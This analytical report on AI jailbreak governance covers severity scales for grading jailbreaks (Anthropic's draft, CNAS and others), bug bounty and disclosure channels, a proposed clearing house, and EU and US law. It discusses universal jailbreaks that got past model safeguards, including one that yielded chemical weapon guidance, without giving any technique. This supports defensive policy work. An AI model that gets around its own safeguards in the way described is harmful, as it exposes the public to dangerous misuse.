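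The draft has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the points.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools attackers already have. The top score is for output that is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of ten still supplies the expertise. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

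Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on, and one that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is the effort needed to go from knowing the technique to running an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak already on a public forum gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets none.

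CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, for the government to use. The two schemes overlap a good deal.

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help obtained | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality: one prompt, one domain or several |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth: single question, conversation or long agentic task |
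| Effort to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single questions long before it worked on attacks with several steps, and a scale without depth would have given both stages much the same score. Anthropic's draft could reflect depth only indirectly, since a technique that fails on long tasks gives an attacker less capability and covers fewer steps.

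In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style rating system that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, has a framework with three dimensions, including one that the others leave out, "blast radius", which is the reach of a technique across models (*Jailbreak Evaluation*). This reach affects the response because each company whose product is vulnerable has to make its own repair.

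### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging library. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let outsiders run their own code on affected servers.

A jailbreak's CJS score depends partly on what other tools can already do, so a model can do the same thing in two cases and score differently. Anthropic gives two versions of a case in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can. The capability gain counts in both, because the attacker gets a way into a large part of the internet that nobody else has. If a present-day model finds the same flaw after a jailbreak, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it, so the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

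Going by Anthropic's own test results, the jailbreak that led the government to shut down Fable 5, a leading model, would also score at or near zero for capability gain. On this scale, the finding would rate as informational or not much higher. A critic could fairly reply that Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and was unlikely to produce one that made the incident look grave.

The treatment of zero can be defended, though, because a bypass that provides only what a scanner would does no direct harm. It still shows that the classifier has a gap, and a developer who files it under "informational" and forgets it could miss a more serious jailbreak that someone later builds from it.

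### What a score leaves to judgement

Adding up points hides some differences. Suppose, with invented scores, that one jailbreak gives expert-level help (4 points) but scores 0 on the other three axes because it works on a single vulnerability, takes great skill to use and is known to one research team. Another scores 1 on every axis. Both total 4, yet the first might help someone break into a bank's network, while the second might only save a novice an afternoon of work. To address this, Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a level, but never lower it, if a particular output is dangerous enough on its own, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. That rule is sensible when the assessor is a company that would prefer a low score, but it doesn't help if the company has already scored the capability gain at zero.

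Capability gain is also the hardest axis to score, because it depends on what else is available at the time. Once Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, any jailbreak that unlocked only what Kimi K3 does freely no longer provided any capability gain. Discoverability can jump from zero to the maximum score when someone posts a screenshot. Each score therefore needs a date, and probably a review a month later.

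Severity also differs from likelihood. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC is a decision tree for choosing how fast to act. People built them partly because CVSS scores alone were a poor guide to priorities. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, and many flaws with high scores never cause trouble. A jailbreak scale will probably have the same problem, with much less data on what attackers do.

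Someone then has to decide what a given score should trigger. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that is being used to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures immediately, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. CNAS lists possible steps from mild to drastic: repairing the specific jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It adds that governments can strengthen whatever the jailbreak threatens, for example by helping hospitals secure their networks. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off public access.

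### Where someone can report a jailbreak

A grading scale helps only if findings reach someone who can apply it. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave of FAR.AI surveyed the channels for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026 and found most of them inadequate. Both have an interest, since they find jailbreaks themselves and FAR.AI tests models for several developers, but they also know the channels first-hand.

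OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings that the company grades against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Some bounties are open for only a month or two and cover only one product.

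The secrecy has a purpose, because a universal jailbreak that leaks before it is fixed could give dangerous information to anyone who copies it. But these terms restrict much more than that purpose requires. They don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, and they leave governments and the public to rely on what the developer chooses to reveal. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some skilled people evidently won't sign one. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many users of the forum Hacker News objected to the agreement, and one who was interested in the area said that signing it was "a lot to ask".

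Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it at a time that suits both sides, and report it to other companies. The programme does not pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between the two programmes reflects outside pressure after the June suspension, not a difference in risk. They are probably right about the timing, but there is also a case for treating weapons more strictly. A software maker can repair a flaw after a leak, but nobody can repair people's vulnerability to a nerve agent. That would justify permanent secrecy about the model's answers, but not about the fact that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it.

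Elsewhere there was often no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which cover problems such as stolen data and broken logins. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

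Google does not think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers that users report bad answers through the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that a user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill in a form about unlawful content, with no guarantee of action. Neither route has a place to describe the method behind the answer. The two also dispute Google's claim about fixing jailbreaks, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

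The Fable 5 case partly supports both sides. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon technique in about two weeks, so fixing a particular jailbreak doesn't always require a long-term effort. But the fix also blocked some harmless requests from ordinary users, and AISI's repeated success against OpenAI's repaired safeguards suggests that fixing one jailbreak leaves many others. Google is therefore right that the underlying weakness will take years to reduce, if anyone manages it. That doesn't justify a company having no address where outsiders can report a working universal jailbreak.

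Companies may also keep quiet to limit their liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents its model's risks may be creating evidence for a later negligence claim. A firm that never acknowledges a report can say that it didn't know about the problem. Researchers have legal worries too, because looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a service's rules, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws often exclude jailbreaks.

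### A clearing house

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre, Appel and more than 30 co-authors from machine learning, law and security found that many researchers never report the flaws they discover, or tell only one of the developers affected. They proposed a standard report form, legal wording to protect researchers who act in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to every company concerned.

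Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a central body for handling jailbreak reports, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. Since 1988, CERT has taken in reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs across the affected companies and then published advisories. The AI body would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside experts, and notify all the affected developers and the relevant parts of government at once. The finder would receive credit and a bounty funded jointly by the developers, and could publish a general account after staying silent for a limited period. The body would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model and how long the repairs took.

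Some parts of this exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT centre's process, though it works only if developers respond. An executive order of 2 June created a clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities within the US government, and Anthropic has promised to take part. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and decide when to make it public. Developers already exchange some findings privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of jailbreaks with one another, according to its *Progress Update*. This helps them repair their models but doesn't show outsiders how often the models break.

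The comparison with software has limits. An update removes a software flaw from every copy that installs it, so there is a clear point at which secrecy can end. A jailbreak that a classifier blocks 99% of the time is only mostly fixed, and a small variation may still work. A clearing house would have to decide when a fix is good enough for publication, and it would sometimes get this wrong. It also couldn't do much about downloaded models, whose users don't have to install updates. Even so, it would be better than the present arrangement, which leaves a researcher with a dangerous finding to choose between promising indefinite silence, sending an email that goes unanswered and posting on social media.

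### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, its accompanying code of practice, California's SB 53 and the White House Accord of September 2026 all bear on how well safeguards must withstand manipulation. None sets a number that a regulator could check, such as a maximum attack success rate.

| | Who must follow it | Level of robustness | Tests | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models | No stated level, but they must reduce serious risks | Adversarial testing | Documentation and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
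| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | "Sufficiently robust", without a figure | Model evaluations, some by outsiders | Detailed reports to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Large developers | None | None prescribed; developers describe and follow their own | Safety framework and model reports to the public, incidents to the state |
| White House Accord | Companies that volunteer | None announced | Outside auditors | None among the announced deadlines |

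The AI Act's strictest duties for general models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The US government improvised the same power from export law in June, but the Act sets a procedure for using it and applies it regardless of the user's nationality.

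The July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and it comes closest to demanding a level of robustness. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. What counts as sufficient depends on risk tiers and acceptance criteria that each company writes, though the AI Office can challenge them. A company could meet the wording with a test that its model easily passes, so the strength of the commitment depends largely on how firmly the AI Office challenges weak criteria.

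Signatories to the code also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model in good faith, and not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk. These disclosure terms are much closer to software security practice than those of the weapons bounties. They may not help a bounty hunter, though, because the promise covers evaluators whom the company has admitted for this purpose.

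SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. The duty to follow the framework matters because it makes specific promises enforceable. For example, a company could be penalized for breaking a promise to release no model on which experts could find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. The drawback is that a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise something vaguer.

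The Act and SB 53 probably would not have required a report of the Amazon jailbreak. Both define reportable incidents mostly by actual harm, such as deaths, injuries or serious disruption, and the researchers harmed nobody. A developer could therefore comply fully with both laws without telling a regulator about a universal jailbreak.

Companies have started to write single documents to comply with both laws. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template that draws on the code and on SB 53, with sections on risk tiers, safety measures, outside evaluators and monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company learns from "serious incidents or critical safety incidents", the European and Californian terms respectively. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and describes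 its approach to harmful manipulation by AI as at an early stage.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

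An audit of internal controls can establish that a company tests its safeguards, keeps records and responds to reports. Such an audit could have forced SpaceXAI to answer the email it received. But a company can have excellent procedures and still have a model whose safeguards can be broken in six hours, so how much these audits help against manipulation by users will depend on whether the January standards include an attack on the safeguards.

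A rule that did set a level of resistance could use the units that testers already use, hours of expert work or dollars per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every defence in the standard is already used in other developers' products. Requiring this standard would be a modest demand, since a company could meet it by copying its competitors. Any fixed level would need frequent revision as attacks improve, which is a reason to have a standards body set the figure instead of writing it into the statute.

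The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch such a body themselves, without government oversight, around the end of 2026. They know more about safeguards than any regulator does, but they would also set the standard their own products must meet, much as they now grade the jailbreaks that other people find in them.

### Outside ratings of developers

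Several outside groups publish comparisons, and they measure different things. Artificial Analysis scores how models respond to requests, and Gray Swan has measured resistance to chemical and biological misuse in 54 models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses a panel of outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, although the grades come from the panel.

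Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the summer index and led five of the six areas, partly because of its relative openness and its safety framework. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The ranking is partly consistent with FAR.AI's attack tests, in which xAI's Grok was the easiest of four models to break.

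Risk assessment is the area closest to this subject, and includes how companies test their models and whether they let outsiders do so. OpenAI led this area because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a wider range of external testers. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it got the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a C+, which the index associates with "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Two of the three companies with a C+ have at least some channel for reporting jailbreaks and the third has decided against having one, so the grade is too coarse to guide a researcher with something to report.

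Mistral, the leading European developer, came last overall, although the institute regards the EU as a leader in regulating AI safety. This result is so far weak evidence about whether the AI Act works, because the index came out in July and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August.
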